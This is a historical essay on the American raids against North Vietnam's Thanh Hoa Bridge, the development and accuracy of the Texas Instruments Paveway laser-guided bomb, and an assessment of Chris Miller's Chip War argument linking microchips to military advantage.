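# The Thanh Hoa Bridge, Paveway bombs and the argument from microchips to military AI

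## The raids on the Thanh Hoa Bridge, 1965 to 1972

The Thanh Hoa Bridge carries a road and a railway over the Song Ma river in northern Vietnam. From April 1965, during the Vietnam War, American aircraft attacked it repeatedly but failed to bring it down. They mostly used unguided bombs, which cannot correct their path after release. On 13 May 1972, F-4 Phantom fighters knocked its western span off its abutment with laser-guided bombs, which steer towards the reflection of a laser that a person aims at the target. The guidance kits, named Paveway, came from Texas Instruments, a Dallas company that also pioneered the integrated circuit, or chip, which combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller treats the episode as the start of warfare built on microelectronics, and similar reasoning now appears in arguments about military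 AI. This reasoning depends on what happened at the bridge, but accounts of the raids disagree on many points.

The fullest account of the raids is the US Air Force's own, *The Tale of Two Bridges and The Battle for the Skies* (Lavalle, 1976), a monograph by officers of the service's staff colleges, edited by Lavalle. The official online edition is the Air Force History and Museums Program's *Tale of Two Bridges*. Airmen wrote it about airmen, with evident pride, and its claims of hits should be treated with some care. But it describes the bombing raid by raid, with aircraft and bomb loads, and several of the round figures in later histories prove unreliable when checked against it.

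### The bridge

The French built the first bridge on the site. In 1945 the Viet Minh, the movement fighting French rule, destroyed it by loading two locomotives with explosives and crashing them into each other at mid-span. North Vietnam began a replacement in 1957 with help from Chinese technicians, and Ho Chi Minh opened it in 1964. The Vietnamese called it Ham Rong, or the Dragon's Jaw.

The Thanh Hoa Bridge stood seventy miles south of Hanoi on the railway that ran towards the border with South Vietnam. Supplies going south by rail had to cross it, and so did many trucks. In 1964 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a list of 94 important targets in North Vietnam and put the bridge fourteenth. The Paul Doumer Bridge at Hanoi, where four of the country's five main railway lines crossed the Red River, was twelfth.

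The new bridge was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide. Two steel truss spans met on a concrete pier 16 feet thick in the middle of the river, and their outer ends rested on reinforced concrete abutments, 30 to 40 feet thick, set into hillsides. The cross-section mattered most to a bomber pilot. The truss that held the bridge up enclosed only the middle 12 feet, where a single railway track ran. A 22-foot road lane hung off each side, and a bomb that blew a hole in one did little to the structure. The builders used methods that Lavalle calls crude by Western standards, and far more steel and concrete than the traffic required.

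The circular error probable (CEP), the standard measure of bombing accuracy, is the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. *Precision Guided Munitions* (Gillespie, 2002) puts the average CEP in the mid-1960s at 100 to 1,000 feet, depending on tactics, target and weather. If bombs scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, even the best of these figures, 100 feet, means a standard deviation of about 85 feet in any one direction. A bomb aimed at the centre line then has roughly a 6 per cent chance of landing on a strip 12 feet wide, and a 26 per cent chance of landing anywhere on a deck 56 feet wide. With a CEP of 20 feet, the chance of hitting the narrow strip would be about 28 per cent, though in either case a hit was useful only if the bomb was big enough to cut the truss.

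### April 1965

Gillespie writes that 79 F-105 fighter-bombers made the first attack, on 3 April 1965, dropping 638 750-pound bombs, firing 300 rockets and missiles, and losing five aircraft. Those figures combine two raids. The force on 3 April had 79 aircraft, but only 46 were F-105s. Ten others were tankers, two took photographs, and 21 were F-100 fighters assigned to escort, rescue cover, weather reconnaissance and attacks on anti-aircraft guns. Sixteen of the F-105s carried missiles and thirty carried eight bombs each, but half of those thirty were also assigned to the guns. So 31 aircraft attacked the bridge that day, with 120 bombs and 32 missiles. The whole force carried 254 bombs, and the 48 F-105s that returned the next morning carried 384, for a total of 638. The five losses were two aircraft on the first day and three on the second.

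The missiles were Bullpups, precision-guided weapons that a pilot steered by radio with a small joystick while watching a flare on the missile's tail. Pilots hit the bridge with them on the first day of the campaign, but the 250-pound missiles only charred the steel. Lavalle compares the effect to firing "B-B pellets at a Sherman tank". Each pilot also had to fly a second pass under fire to launch his second missile. A strong south-west wind then carried several strings of bombs on to the far bank, although pilots were releasing them from around 4,000 feet, well within reach of the guns. The last flight corrected for the wind and hit the roadway and superstructure.

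The planners did not use Bullpups in the 4 April raid. According to Lavalle, more than 300 of the 384 bombs dropped were hits, which is hard to believe. With a CEP of 100 feet, one would expect about a hundred to hit the whole deck, so "hits" probably includes the approaches and near misses. But the bombs did damage the bridge. Some went through the railway into the river, several truss beams disappeared, and the eastern span sagged but did not fall. The monograph concludes that 750-pound bombs "just were not big enough". North Vietnamese fighters also shot down two F-105s that were circling while they waited their turn, in the first such attack of the war.

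Repair crews had trains crossing again by early May. Twenty-eight F-105s closed the bridge again on 7 May, losing one aircraft, and four aircraft with 32 bombs closed it again on 30 May. By the middle of that month, American pilots had attacked 27 bridges in North Vietnam with the same unguided bombs and destroyed all except the Thanh Hoa Bridge.

### The Navy, the floating mines and the Walleye

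From June 1965 the raids were flown mainly by the Navy, from carriers off the coast. In its first year it sent 65 aircraft in some 24 small attacks and dropped about 128 tons of ordnance. It used bombs of up to 2,000 pounds and missiles with warheads of up to 1,000 pounds. The attacks wrecked both road lanes, which made the remaining target even narrower, and left the approaches looking like what one official called "a valley on the moon". In some seasons cloud and haze limited visual attacks to two to four a month, and crews repaired the bridge between them.

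In May 1966 the Air Force tried using very large mines against the bridge. Its armament laboratory in Florida had designed a pancake-shaped 5,000-pound mine, eight feet across, to float down the river and explode when its sensors detected the metal of the bridge overhead. A C-130 transport dropped five of them upstream on the night of 30 May. A captured North Vietnamese sailor later told his interrogators that four had exploded but did little damage to the bridge, whose deck was about fifty feet above the water. A second C-130 sent the following night did not return, and one of the two fighters sent to distract the defenders was also lost.

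The next weapon used against the bridge was the Walleye, a glide bomb with a television camera in its nose. Before release, the pilot placed crosshairs on a point of strong contrast, and the bomb steered itself to that point. Attack Squadron 212 used a scale model of the bridge and a movable lamp as the sun to work out that contrast at the chosen spot would be best at 2.12 in the afternoon. Army demolition experts advised on where the structure was weakest. On 12 March 1967, three A-4 Skyhawks each released one Walleye. All three bombs hit the aim point, within five feet of one another, but the bridge remained standing.

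This is about as clean a natural experiment as war provides, because the bombs were almost perfectly accurate, specialists had picked the aim point, and the charge was modest. Lavalle gives the warhead as 1,000 pounds. Spencer (2019), in *Dragon's Jaw*, a study for the Australian air force, gives 250, which is also his figure for the Bullpup and may be a slip. Either charge was too small for that truss, but the Navy put every other bridge it attacked with Walleyes out of use. Of another 68 Walleyes it dropped on bridges, barracks and power plants, 65 hit.

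The Navy went back to ordinary bombing, flying 97 sorties (a sortie is one mission flown by one aircraft) and dropping about 215 tons of bombs between late April and the end of September 1967. On 28 January 1968, a force of 44 Navy and Air Force fighters attacked for more than three hours and twisted some girders. That spring President Johnson stopped the bombing of the northern part of North Vietnam, and nobody attacked the bridge for four years. The "seven years" in popular accounts consisted of three years of raids, a long pause in which North Vietnam made substantial repairs, and a few more weeks of raids in 1972.

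### Two raids in the spring of 1972

North Vietnam invaded the South on 30 March 1972 with tanks and massed infantry, and President Nixon sent bombers north again. The Air Force now had both television-guided and laser-guided bombs in the 2,000-pound class and above. The 8th Tactical Fighter Wing, which flew Phantoms from Ubon in Thailand, received both kinds.

Later writers confuse its first attempt on the Dragon's Jaw, on 27 April, with the second. The Air Force Historical Foundation, in an entry for that date, writes that twelve Phantoms with Paveway bombs knocked the bridge off its western abutment. According to Lavalle, only eight of the twelve carried guided bombs, and the other four scattered chaff, fine metallic strips that confuse radar. Cloud covered the target, and the crews with laser-guided bombs could not use them because the bombs need an unbroken view of the illuminated spot.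 Crews with television-guided bombs dropped five, which shook the bridge badly and closed it to vehicles, but it remained standing. Spencer writes that the crews also dropped laser-guided bombs, of a lighter type, but that the weather spoiled their guidance. He agrees that the raid failed and that a second one had to finish the job.

The attack came on 13 May, three days into Linebacker, the larger bombing campaign against North Vietnam's supply system. In good weather, fourteen Phantoms attacked with fifteen 2,000-pound and nine 3,000-pound laser-guided bombs. Photographs taken afterwards showed the western span off its abutment and the superstructure so twisted that no train would cross for months. The North Vietnamese fired heavily but damaged no aircraft. Gillespie gives the same numbers of guided bombs but twelve aircraft, while Spencer gives fourteen aircraft but 26 bombs.

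Both omit the forty-eight unguided 500-pound bombs that Lavalle says the force also carried. Those are unlikely to have moved a span that had withstood hundreds of larger bombs, but no account identifies which bombs did. The successful raid delivered 81,000 pounds of bombs in total, most of it in much larger bombs than those used in the failed raid of 4 April 1965, which delivered 288,000 pounds.

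### How many sorties, how many aircraft

Writers usually convey the achievement by comparing that one raid with all the earlier ones, but their figures for the earlier raids conflict. Gillespie writes in one chapter that traffic was still crossing after 869 sorties, and in a note to a later chapter that the bridge survived 700 sorties and 12,500 tons of bombs, with 29 aircraft lost. He cites the same Air Force report for both, Porter's *Linebacker* (1973). Spencer quotes the historian and former pilot Walter Boyne, who gives 871 sorties and 11 aircraft lost. Coonts and Tillman, in *First Laser Bombs Bust the Dragon's Jaw*, put the losses at a dozen aircraft.

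The attacking aircraft that Lavalle counts in his monograph total fewer than 400, including those of 1972. He also mentions strikes in late 1966 and early 1967 without giving numbers, and these would raise the total, but probably not double it. Totals of 869 or 871 therefore seem to include escorts, gun-suppression flights and other support. The figure of 700 may be a narrower count of the same operations, or just a rounder number.

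The figure of 12,500 tons cannot be right for 700 sorties. An F-105 with eight 750-pound bombs carried three tons, and the Navy's recorded raids averaged about two tons per aircraft. At those rates, 700 sorties would deliver roughly 1,400 to 2,100 tons. Either the figure has an extra digit or it covers bombing across the whole district.

The monograph describes eight aircraft losses: two on 3 April 1965, three on 4 April, one on 7 May, and the transport and the fighter in May 1966. Adding a few Navy aircraft would give a total of 11 or 12. The figure of 29 must cover more than the raids on the bridge, perhaps every aircraft that went down near Thanh Hoa, whatever its mission. Comparing it with the raid of 13 May 1972, in which no aircraft were lost, is therefore probably a comparison of losses across a whole area over several years with losses at one target on one day.

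### Weight, accuracy and the rest

Unguided 3,000-pound bombs might well have dropped the span in 1965 if the Air Force had been able to place them on the truss. According to the monograph, experts had concluded by 1966 that the job needed weapons of 2,000 to 3,000 pounds. The bombs used in 1972 were two to four times as heavy as the earlier 750-pound bombs and also far more accurate, so one successful raid is not enough to separate the effect of weight from that of accuracy.

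The failure of three Walleyes shows that accuracy with a smaller charge was not enough. The failure of the Navy's heavier bombs suggests that weight without accuracy was not enough either, but this evidence is weaker because Lavalle does not say how many 2,000-pound bombs were dropped or how many hit the truss. Most likely, destroying the bridge required landing a very heavy bomb in a very small space, and guidance made this practical from a height at which crews could expect to survive.

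The Paul Doumer Bridge is a better comparison, because the Air Force attacked it with heavy bombs both before and after guided bombs became available. The French-built bridge was longer and lighter than the Thanh Hoa Bridge, and it was off limits until August 1967. On 11 August, 36 aircraft dropped 94 tons of bombs on it, probably about sixty in all, since most were unguided 3,000-pound bombs. They brought down one rail span and two road spans without losing anyone. North Vietnam reopened the bridge by early October, and further raids that autumn cut it twice more.

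On 10 May 1972 sixteen Phantoms returned with 22 laser-guided and seven television-guided bombs, all of 2,000 pounds, and destroyed one span. The next day four Phantoms dropped eight laser-guided bombs, two of them 3,000-pounders, and brought down three more. The two raids used 37 guided bombs for four spans, compared with about sixty unguided bombs for three. The comparison is crude, since the second day's crews were attacking a weakened structure and the spans were not all alike. Still, it suggests that each guided bomb was roughly twice as effective as an unguided one over the two days, and much more than that on the second, though most of the guided bombs were lighter. General John Vogt, who commanded the Air Force in the theatre, rated one precision weapon as worth a hundred "dumb bombs", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The gain in the Doumer raids was far smaller, perhaps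 because the unguided attack of 1967 had picked crews, good weather and bombs of the right size.

The gain is clearer in the risk to the attackers. In 1967 the leading pair released their weapons at 7,000 and 8,000 feet, while in 1972 one flight leader released his at about 14,000 feet, above much of the gunfire. On 11 May 1972, four aircraft did a job that had earlier taken dozens.

Even so, guidance was one change among several. Chaff now hid the strike force from radar, and Lavalle credits it with much of the fall in losses. The Phantom had a second crew member to work the sights while the pilot flew. Spencer adds that by 1972 planners had tables and statistical methods for matching bombs to targets. He thinks these would have helped them choose the heavier bombs and the aim point for the second raid, but he offers no document showing that they did. The bridge itself had also changed.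 Pilots had been bending its girders since 1965, and five 2,000-pound bombs had shaken it sixteen days before it fell. But the North Vietnamese had also strengthened it with eight extra concrete piers near the approaches, so nobody can now say how much of its original strength was left.

### Repairs, and the end of the war

North Vietnamese crews began repairs at once. The Navy flew eleven more missions against the bridge and the Air Force flew two to delay the work, before Nixon halted the bombing of the North on 23 October 1972. When heavy raids resumed that December, planners left the bridge off the target list because it was still out of use.

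In the 1960s the North Vietnamese responded to each closure of the bridge by moving supplies with pontoon bridges, ferries, trucks at night and porters, and Hanoi kept its war in the South going throughout. The 1972 campaign had more effect, partly because an army with tanks needs fuel and ammunition in bulk. Between early April and the end of June, the wing at Ubon alone destroyed 106 bridges with guided bombs. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *May 10, 1972*, an American government history page, credits Linebacker with helping to stall the invasion. Gillespie argues that precision bombing also brought Hanoi back to the negotiating table, though the United States had also mined and blockaded North Vietnam's ports in the same months and South Vietnamese troops had regained ground.

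The two sides signed a peace agreement in Paris in January 1973, and American forces left. North Vietnam restored the Thanh Hoa Bridge that year. In April 1975 its army took Saigon.

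## How the Paveway bomb worked and how much computing it contained

The laser-guided bombs of May 1972 came out of a small project that began in 1965, within months of the first raids on the Thanh Hoa Bridge. deLeon (1974) and Gillespie both wrote detailed histories of the project. deLeon's *The Laser-Guided Bomb*, a case study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, draws on interviews with participants and on test reports. Gillespie also had company papers and a long 2001 interview with the chief engineer. deLeon and Gillespie agree on how the bomb worked but not on what its development cost.

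### An Army laser and an Air Force problem

Researchers built the first working laser in 1960. Army engineers at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama wanted to use one to guide missiles to tanks, but the equipment weighed far more than the 40 pounds a foot soldier could carry. In late 1962 David Salonimer, a civilian engineer there, showed mathematically that a missile could home on short, regular pulses instead of a continuous beam, and pulses needed a much smaller power supply. The Martin company built a pulsed laser, and in 1964 the Army paid Texas Instruments about $50,000 to study whether the company's Shrike missile, which homed on enemy radar, could home on reflected laser light instead. The Army then cut back the work because the enemy in Vietnam was not using tanks.

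Colonel Joseph Davis, who had flown fighter-bombers in Korea, ran a small Air Force group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that looked for technology that could quickly be put to use in Vietnam. He had seen the Martin laser demonstrated and thought it could guide a bomb. In Gillespie's account, Davis met Weldon Word, a 34-year-old engineer from Texas Instruments, in June 1965 and took photographs of bomb damage out of his desk drawer. In one, the two men counted more than 800 craters around the Thanh Hoa Bridge, which was still standing. Davis wanted a bomb that a pilot could release at about 12,000 feet, above the worst of the ground fire, and that would land within 30 feet of the target.

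He had no money for development, but he told Word's team that he could get them funds for a dozen bombs if they promised delivery within six months, kept the price below $100,000 and put a proposal on his desk by 7 a.m. on Monday. Word and a colleague spent the weekend writing the eighteen-page proposal by hand.

Gillespie writes that Texas Instruments received $99,000 that September and built the prototypes with it. According to deLeon, the bid was about $98,000, but the contract of 16 November 1965 was for $264,000 because the final version added wind-tunnel tests, flight recorders and other engineering work. The higher figure is probably right, because deLeon's study was written within nine years of the events and lists it beside both competing companies' planned and actual spending, while Gillespie relied largely on Word's memory 35 years later. Either sum was small, since even $264,000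 would have bought fewer than eight of the Navy's Walleyes at $35,000 each.

### From laser spot to moving fins

The weapon depended on a person from start to finish. In the first system that Phantom crews used in combat, the man in the back seat found the target through a sight fixed to the left side of the cockpit. He then kept the laser pointed at the target until the bomb landed, while the pilot flew a gentle left turn. The laser emitted ten pulses of invisible infrared light a second.

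A second aircraft dropped the bomb. The pilot only had to release it inside an imaginary cone above the target. The cone was about a mile across at 12,000 feet. As the bomb fell away, a wire pulled out of a switch, which turned on the bomb's battery. The bomb needed no electrical connection to the aircraft, so any aircraft that could carry the ordinary bomb could carry the guided one.

The seeker was on the bomb's nose, in a housing with a ring-shaped tail like a shuttlecock's. Engineers called it the "birdie head". It swivelled freely, and the airflow kept it pointing in the direction the bomb was travelling, even when the bomb's body tilted. A filter blocked light at wavelengths other than the laser's, and a lens focused the reflected laser light into a small blurred circle on a roughly coin-sized silicon disc divided into four separate sections.

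If the bomb was heading straight for the laser spot, light fell equally on all four sections. If it was heading too far to one side, the circle moved off centre and one section received more light than the others. The electronics compared the four signals and swung the matching pair of fins as far as they would go, 5.5 degrees, to bring the bomb back on course. The fins returned to neutral once the circle was central again, and the cycle repeated until impact.

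The fins had no intermediate settings, so a small error produced the same movement as a large one. Engineers called this "bang-bang" control, after the noise it made. A household thermostat controls a boiler in much the same way, by switching it fully on or off. The bomb weaved towards its target, widely for the first few seconds and then less and less. The weaving slowed it down, and Coonts and Tillman write that a release below 10,000 feet was almost pointless.

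### The guidance computer

The engineers' drawings label the electronics a "guidance computer". It consisted of five printed circuit boards, which compared the signals from the detector and switched the fins. Gillespie says the boards contained transistors and early integrated circuits and were indistinguishable from the electronics of the Shrike, a missile already in production by 1963.

This was a computer only in a narrow sense. It steered the bomb towards whatever reflected laser light of the right wavelength. It ran no stored program, held no picture of the target and could not tell a bridge from a lorry. During testing, part of the beam bounced around inside the Phantom's canopy and made a second, fainter spot on the ground, which the seeker could follow instead of the real one. According to deLeon, the engineers fixed this by making the seeker less sensitive. The man in the back seat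 had to choose the target, recognise it from the air and follow it.

The designers also avoided electronics where a mechanical part would do. Word's first sketch had the seeker fixed rigidly to a fin, so the position of the light would have depended on the bomb's tilt as well as its course. Engineers normally used gyroscopes to correct for this. One Saturday evening Dick Johnson, the team's aerodynamics specialist, thought of a simpler solution. Test aircraft carried a swivelling probe to measure the angle of the airflow, and he suggested putting the seeker in one. The team spent the rest of the weekend simulating the idea on an analogue computer in the company's research laboratory. Johnson later checked the shape of the bomb by dropping ten-inch models into a swimming pool. When Word presented the birdie head to military specialists in August 1965, they laughed, and Salonimer had to persuade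 them at the blackboard that the theory was sound.

The detector, a light sensor that did no computing, depended more on advanced semiconductor work than any other part of the bomb. Texas Instruments, perhaps the world's leading semiconductor manufacturer, did not make it. The managers of its semiconductor business saw little profit in a small order for unusually pure silicon, so Word's team went to Harshaw Chemical instead.

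Gillespie names the laser and the integrated circuit as the two inventions that made precision guidance possible, but his account suggests that the laser mattered more. During the Second World War, before the transistor was invented, American engineers had already built bombs with on-off fin control, tried vanes that kept a television camera pointing along a bomb's path, and used a light-sensitive cell in four sections to find a target. They lacked a way to make an ordinary bridge or gun position stand out from its surroundings, which the laser later provided. Transistors and chips made the electronics light and rugged, which must have helped in a kit that was destroyed on its first use. But neither history describes a version without chips, so it is hard to say how much the chips helped.

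### The test drops and the rival bomb

The Air Force also paid Autonetics, a division of North American Aviation, $442,000 for five guided bombs of a different design. Autonetics and Texas Instruments both started with the same 750-pound bomb and used a four-part silicon detector and integrated circuits. But the Autonetics bomb used gyroscopes and moved its fins by an amount that depended on the size of the error. Most of the specialists involved expected this design to work better. It was also much more complicated, and each test bomb cost about three times as much.

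Both teams tested their bombs at Eglin, Texas Instruments from 28 July 1966 and Autonetics from 5 October. Gillespie gives these distances between the target and the point of impact:

| Drop | Texas Instruments | Autonetics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 feet | 975 feet |
| 2 | 76 feet | 82 feet |
| 3 | several hundred feet | 24 feet |
| 4 | several hundred feet | 52 feet |
| 5 | 28 feet | – |
| 6 | 28 feet | – |
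| 7 | 12 feet | – |
| 8 | 10 feet | – |

After each drop, the Texas Instruments engineers dug the flight recorder out of the ground and looked for faults. They found that someone had wired up, down, left and right backwards on the fourth bomb. From the fifth drop on, they made the test harder. The sixth target was an Army truck. On the seventh drop, testers deliberately set the aim point 1,000 feet off. On the eighth, they set it 500 feet off, and a man in a light aircraft a mile away aimed the laser, which was mounted on a rifle stock. In all the earlier drops, the laser had stood on a tripod on the ground.

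The last four misses in the table average 19.5 feet. That average excludes the failures, and the engineers were still changing the bomb between drops, so it is better evidence of how quickly they found faults than of how accurate a finished weapon would be. Over all eight drops, half the bombs landed within 28 feet of the target.

Gillespie counts ten drops and deLeon eight. The tenth was a demonstration, which may explain part of the difference. In January 1967 the team assembled one last kit from the remaining parts and fitted it to a 3,000-pound bomb, which destroyed a wooden footbridge the testers had built over a plastic-lined pool. This happened ten minutes before Word was due to brief a general at the Pentagon.

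The Air Force stopped testing the Autonetics bomb the same month. After four drops of each bomb, the results had given no reason to prefer the Texas Instruments one. deLeon points out that it was more accurate only in the extra drops that its low price allowed. Pilots also had good reason to prefer it. With the Autonetics bomb, they had to dive almost straight at the target until the seeker found the laser spot, then pull up and work through several switches before release. They had to turn gently on the way to the target, because sharp turns could damage the seeker. The Air Force chose the cheaper, simpler bomb. Both contained integrated circuits, so chips do not explain why one succeeded and the other failed.

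### Combat accuracy and price

In May 1967 the Air Force ordered 50 improved kits for $1.35 million. In the first trials that November, two of four bombs fell unguided because of battery faults, and the other two missed by more than 100 feet. By April 1968 the bomb worked well enough that eight with live warheads destroyed all their targets in Florida, with a CEP of 40 feet.

The wing at Ubon then tried two versions in combat between May and August 1968. Half of the 750-pound bombs landed within 75 feet of the target. Half of the 2,000-pound Mark 84s landed within 20 feet, and one in four hit the target directly. Gillespie attributes most of the improvement to the Mark 84's slimmer shape and, above all, to new steering fins on the nose instead of the tail. Better electronics had little to do with it, as Gillespie mentions only minor changes to the seeker.

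An Air Force report later gave the production model a CEP of zero because observers counted each direct hit as a miss of zero feet. In December 1968 and January 1969, they recorded 26 of 42 bombs as direct hits, so more than half had a miss distance of zero. Coonts and Tillman's figures for the year from February 1972 are more useful because they cover some 10,600 laser-guided bombs. Of these, 48 per cent were direct hits, and the CEP was less than 25 feet.

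The price of a kit fell as its accuracy improved. Gillespie puts it at $10,000 for the handmade prototypes of 1966 and about $3,000 in 1972. The first figure may simply be $99,000 divided by ten. deLeon gives about $16,000 for the first production order, in January 1968, and $3,100 in 1972. He attributes the fall to mass production and small design changes, such as replacing the stainless steel parts inherited from the Shrike with aluminium ones. These prices exclude the bomb and the laser equipment on the aircraft.

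### What a smaller CEP is worth

A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters so much. Suppose that a bomb counts as a hit if it lands within a distance *r* of the aim point. If bombs scatter around that point in a circular, bell-shaped pattern, the chance that any one of them hits is

*P* = 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²)

When *r* equals the CEP, this gives one half, as the definition of CEP requires.

Davis's goal was 30 feet, which is used here as *r*. For an unguided bomb with a CEP of 300 feet, *r*/CEP is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so *P* is 0.7 per cent. For a guided bomb with a CEP of 20 feet, the ratio is 1.5 and its square is 2.25, so *P* is 79 per cent. The chance of at least one hit with *n* bombs is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. A 90 per cent chance of a hit therefore requires 333 of the unguided bombs or two of the guided ones. The first version tried in combat had a CEP of 75 feet, and 21 of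 those would be needed. The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the CEP, so halving the CEP cuts it to about a quarter.

A CEP of 300 feet overstates the accuracy of the unguided bombs of the time. Coonts and Tillman give 450 feet for F-105s between 1965 and 1968, and 365 feet after equipment and technique improved. But they also report that 5.5 per cent of the F-105s' bombs were direct hits. With a CEP of 450 feet, the formula would give that result only if the targets were about 130 feet in radius, much bigger than most bridges or guns. More bombs probably landed very close to the target, and more landed very far from it, than a bell-shaped pattern predicts. If so, the figure of 333 is too high.

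The calculation also assumes that each drop is independent of the others. Bombs released together share the pilot's error and tend to miss together, and a cloud over the target can cause every laser-guided bomb in a raid to miss. Some kits also failed, and the Air Force's requirement allowed one bomb in five not to guide at all. If the 20-foot CEP describes only the bombs that guided, the calculation calls for three bombs instead of two. A hit also does not always destroy the target. Three Walleyes struck the Thanh Hoa Bridge in 1967 without destroying it.

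Texas Instruments published a more favourable comparison in 1972, based on a computer simulation of attacks with 2,000-pound bombs. The company estimated that destroying 100 representative targets would take nearly 21,000 unguided bombs released by hand, 4,000 released by computer, or 100 laser-guided bombs. By these estimates, computer release reduced the number of unguided bombs needed about fivefold, while adding a laser kit reduced the number about 200-fold compared with manual release. The manufacturer's ratio for laser-guided bombs is surely too high, because one bomb per target leaves no room for failures and about half the bombs dropped in combat that year were not direct hits. However, deLeon notes that RAND's unpublished calculations supported the size of the improvement against hard targets.

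### The conditions of the trials

All these results depended on clear weather. *Second Generation Weaponry in SEA* (Porter, 1970), a wartime Air Force report, notes that the laser-guided bomb, unlike the Walleye, did not need strong contrast. But smoke, rain, fog and low cloud scattered the laser light, and the early equipment was of little use at night.

The crew with the laser also had to be able to keep it on the target. With the first cockpit equipment, the pilot flew a steady turn, which made the aircraft's path easy to predict, and he could not dodge gunfire without spoiling his colleague's aim. Even without violent manoeuvres, crews had trouble holding the laser on the target by hand, according to *Texas Instruments BOLT-117 Laser Guided Bomb*, a National Museum of the U.S. Air Force fact sheet on the 750-pound version. Air Force staff in Washington were worried enough about the danger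 to crews to start work on television and infrared bombs too, which would let a pilot leave as soon as he had released them.

The targets in the Florida tests were favourable too, since the testers chose them and nobody fired back. In late 1967, Air Force analysts used those results to compare the new bomb with unguided weapons, and found that it needed the fewest sorties against 23 of 25 kinds of target. The exceptions were supporting a rifle company in South Vietnam and destroying aircraft behind protective walls in the North. The combat trials of 1968 were a harder test, but they came after that spring's bombing halt, and the Air Force declared the bomb suitable only for conditions like those in Laos and the southernmost part of the North. Crews did not use it against the much heavier defences around Hanoi until 1972. By then Ford's aerospace division had built a pod that hung under the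 aircraft and kept a laser on the target while the pilot manoeuvred, but only six went to Thailand.

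## Miller's case in Chip War and the historical evidence for it

Chris Miller, who teaches international history at Tufts University, became interested in the Paveway bomb through studying the Soviet Union. His earlier books were about Russia. According to a profile by the investment firm Baillie Gifford, he began by wondering why the Soviet Union had struggled to produce guided missiles. In The British Army Review's *When the Chips Are Down*, an interview about the book, Miller says that both superpowers could build nuclear weapons and long-range rockets early in the Cold War, and that the Soviet military did not lack money. A wide gap still opened between them. Miller, who had not yet seen a semiconductor, came to believe that the computers and chips inside the missiles explained it.

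Extracts from the book in Principus' *Chip War*, together with the London Review of Books' *Chip War*, a 2023 review, give the outline of his military argument. It has six steps:

1. American aircraft in Vietnam dropped huge numbers of unguided bombs, and most of them missed. Many guided missiles failed too, because they relied on fragile vacuum tubes.
2. Texas Instruments could make small, rugged and cheap electronics. Weldon Word's team used them in a guided bomb meant to cost no more than an inexpensive family car.
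3. In May 1972 these bombs destroyed the Thanh Hoa Bridge, which had survived years of ordinary bombing.
4. The United States lost the war, and hardly anyone outside a small circle of engineers and military theorists noticed what the bombs had done.
5. In the 1970s the Pentagon adopted an offset strategy, the policy of answering a rival's larger forces with better technology, and spent heavily on weapons built around chips.
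6. In 1991 those weapons helped to crush Iraq's forces in full view of the world. The Soviet Union could not match them because it could not match American chip production.

### The bombs that missed

The London Review of Books reviewer reports Miller as saying that the bridge was the target of 638 bombs in 1965, "every one of which missed". That is wrong, though the mistake may be the reviewer's. The bombs fell over two days, and some damaged the bridge. In an article on the raids, Hollway writes only that many of the first day's bombs missed.

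The reviewer also gives guidance all the credit for the result by writing that Texas Instruments' chips went into "the same bombs" in 1972. The guided bombs were much heavier than those of April 1965.

The broader claim about accuracy is sounder. The review gives an average miss of 420 feet for bombs dropped in Vietnam, which fits the figures that Coonts and Tillman collected for the F-105. However, inaccurate bombing often worked if pilots dropped enough bombs, as it had against 26 other North Vietnamese bridges by mid-May 1965. The Royal Australian Air Force argues that the survival of the Thanh Hoa Bridge forced the Americans to look for new techniques as well as new weapons. The bridge was an unusually hard target, so guidance was more valuable there than it would be against most targets.

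### Vacuum tubes, transistors and chips

The Sparrow III, a missile that American fighters fired at other aircraft, gives Miller better evidence for the importance of electronics. Workers soldered its vacuum tubes by hand, and humidity, hard landings and violent manoeuvres kept breaking them. Watts (2007) reports in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, a study for a Washington defence institute, that the Air Force and Navy kept the missile after its dismal performance in Vietnam, and that the later version with solid-state electronics proved reliable and lethal in 1991.

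This comes close to the comparison Miller needs, since a missile of the same family did the same job with better electronics and far better results. But some twenty years separated the two wars, and the aircraft, the training and the enemy had also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the electronics.

"Solid-state" also covers separate transistors, which were in use well before chips. *Chip War* reports that in 1962 Charles Stark Draper, whose MIT laboratory was designing the Apollo spacecraft's computer, calculated that a computer built with integrated circuits would be a third smaller and lighter than one built with separate transistors. Saving that much size and weight was a great help in a spacecraft, but it was probably less important in a kit attached to a bomb weighing up to 3,000 pounds.

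Miller's case is fairly strong on cost. According to Principus, an integrated circuit from Fairchild, a rival of Texas Instruments, sold for $120 in December 1961 and $15 the following October. Military orders helped the industry learn to make chips in quantity. The Minuteman II nuclear missile alone accounted for 20 per cent of all integrated circuits sold in 1965, and the London Review of Books puts the Defense Department's total share at 72 per cent. Miller says on the podcast From the Crows' Nest that the armed forces would pay top prices for very small production runs, which made the earliest chips possible. When Word's team needed electronics in 1965, other weapons programmes had already paid for much of that learning. But the price of the Paveway kit later fell for more ordinary reasons, such as mass production and cheaper metal parts.

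### Why the Soviet Union fell behind

Miller originally asked about the Soviet Union, and his answer rests on manufacturing. The United States put a computer with Texas Instruments' chips into the Minuteman II in the early 1960s, while the Soviet Union first tested a missile guidance computer with integrated circuits in 1971. Miller also writes in *Chip War* that the CIA studied Soviet microprocessors in 1985 and found that they were copies of American ones, about five years behind.

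Soviet planners chose to copy Western chips, with the help of a large spying operation. In a 2023 talk at the Carnegie Council, Miller explained why this failed. He assumes that computing power doubles about every two years, based on Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. A country ten years behind is therefore five doublings behind and has one thirty-second of its rival's computing power. A stolen design is obsolete by the time engineers have learned to make it.

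The economist Kenneth Flamm doubts that the gap was so clear. In his review of the book, also titled *Chip War*, Flamm (2024) points out that the CIA compared chips on commercial sale and warned that laboratory models and military prototypes might be better. The Soviet Union kept its defence industries separate from its civilian ones, and the CIA estimated that it had secured enough foreign equipment to meet its military needs, at a very high cost. In the mid-1980s, the US National Security Agency found Soviet devices that recorded keystrokes inside electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The devices dated back to the mid-1970s and contained integrated circuits that impressed the agency's engineers.

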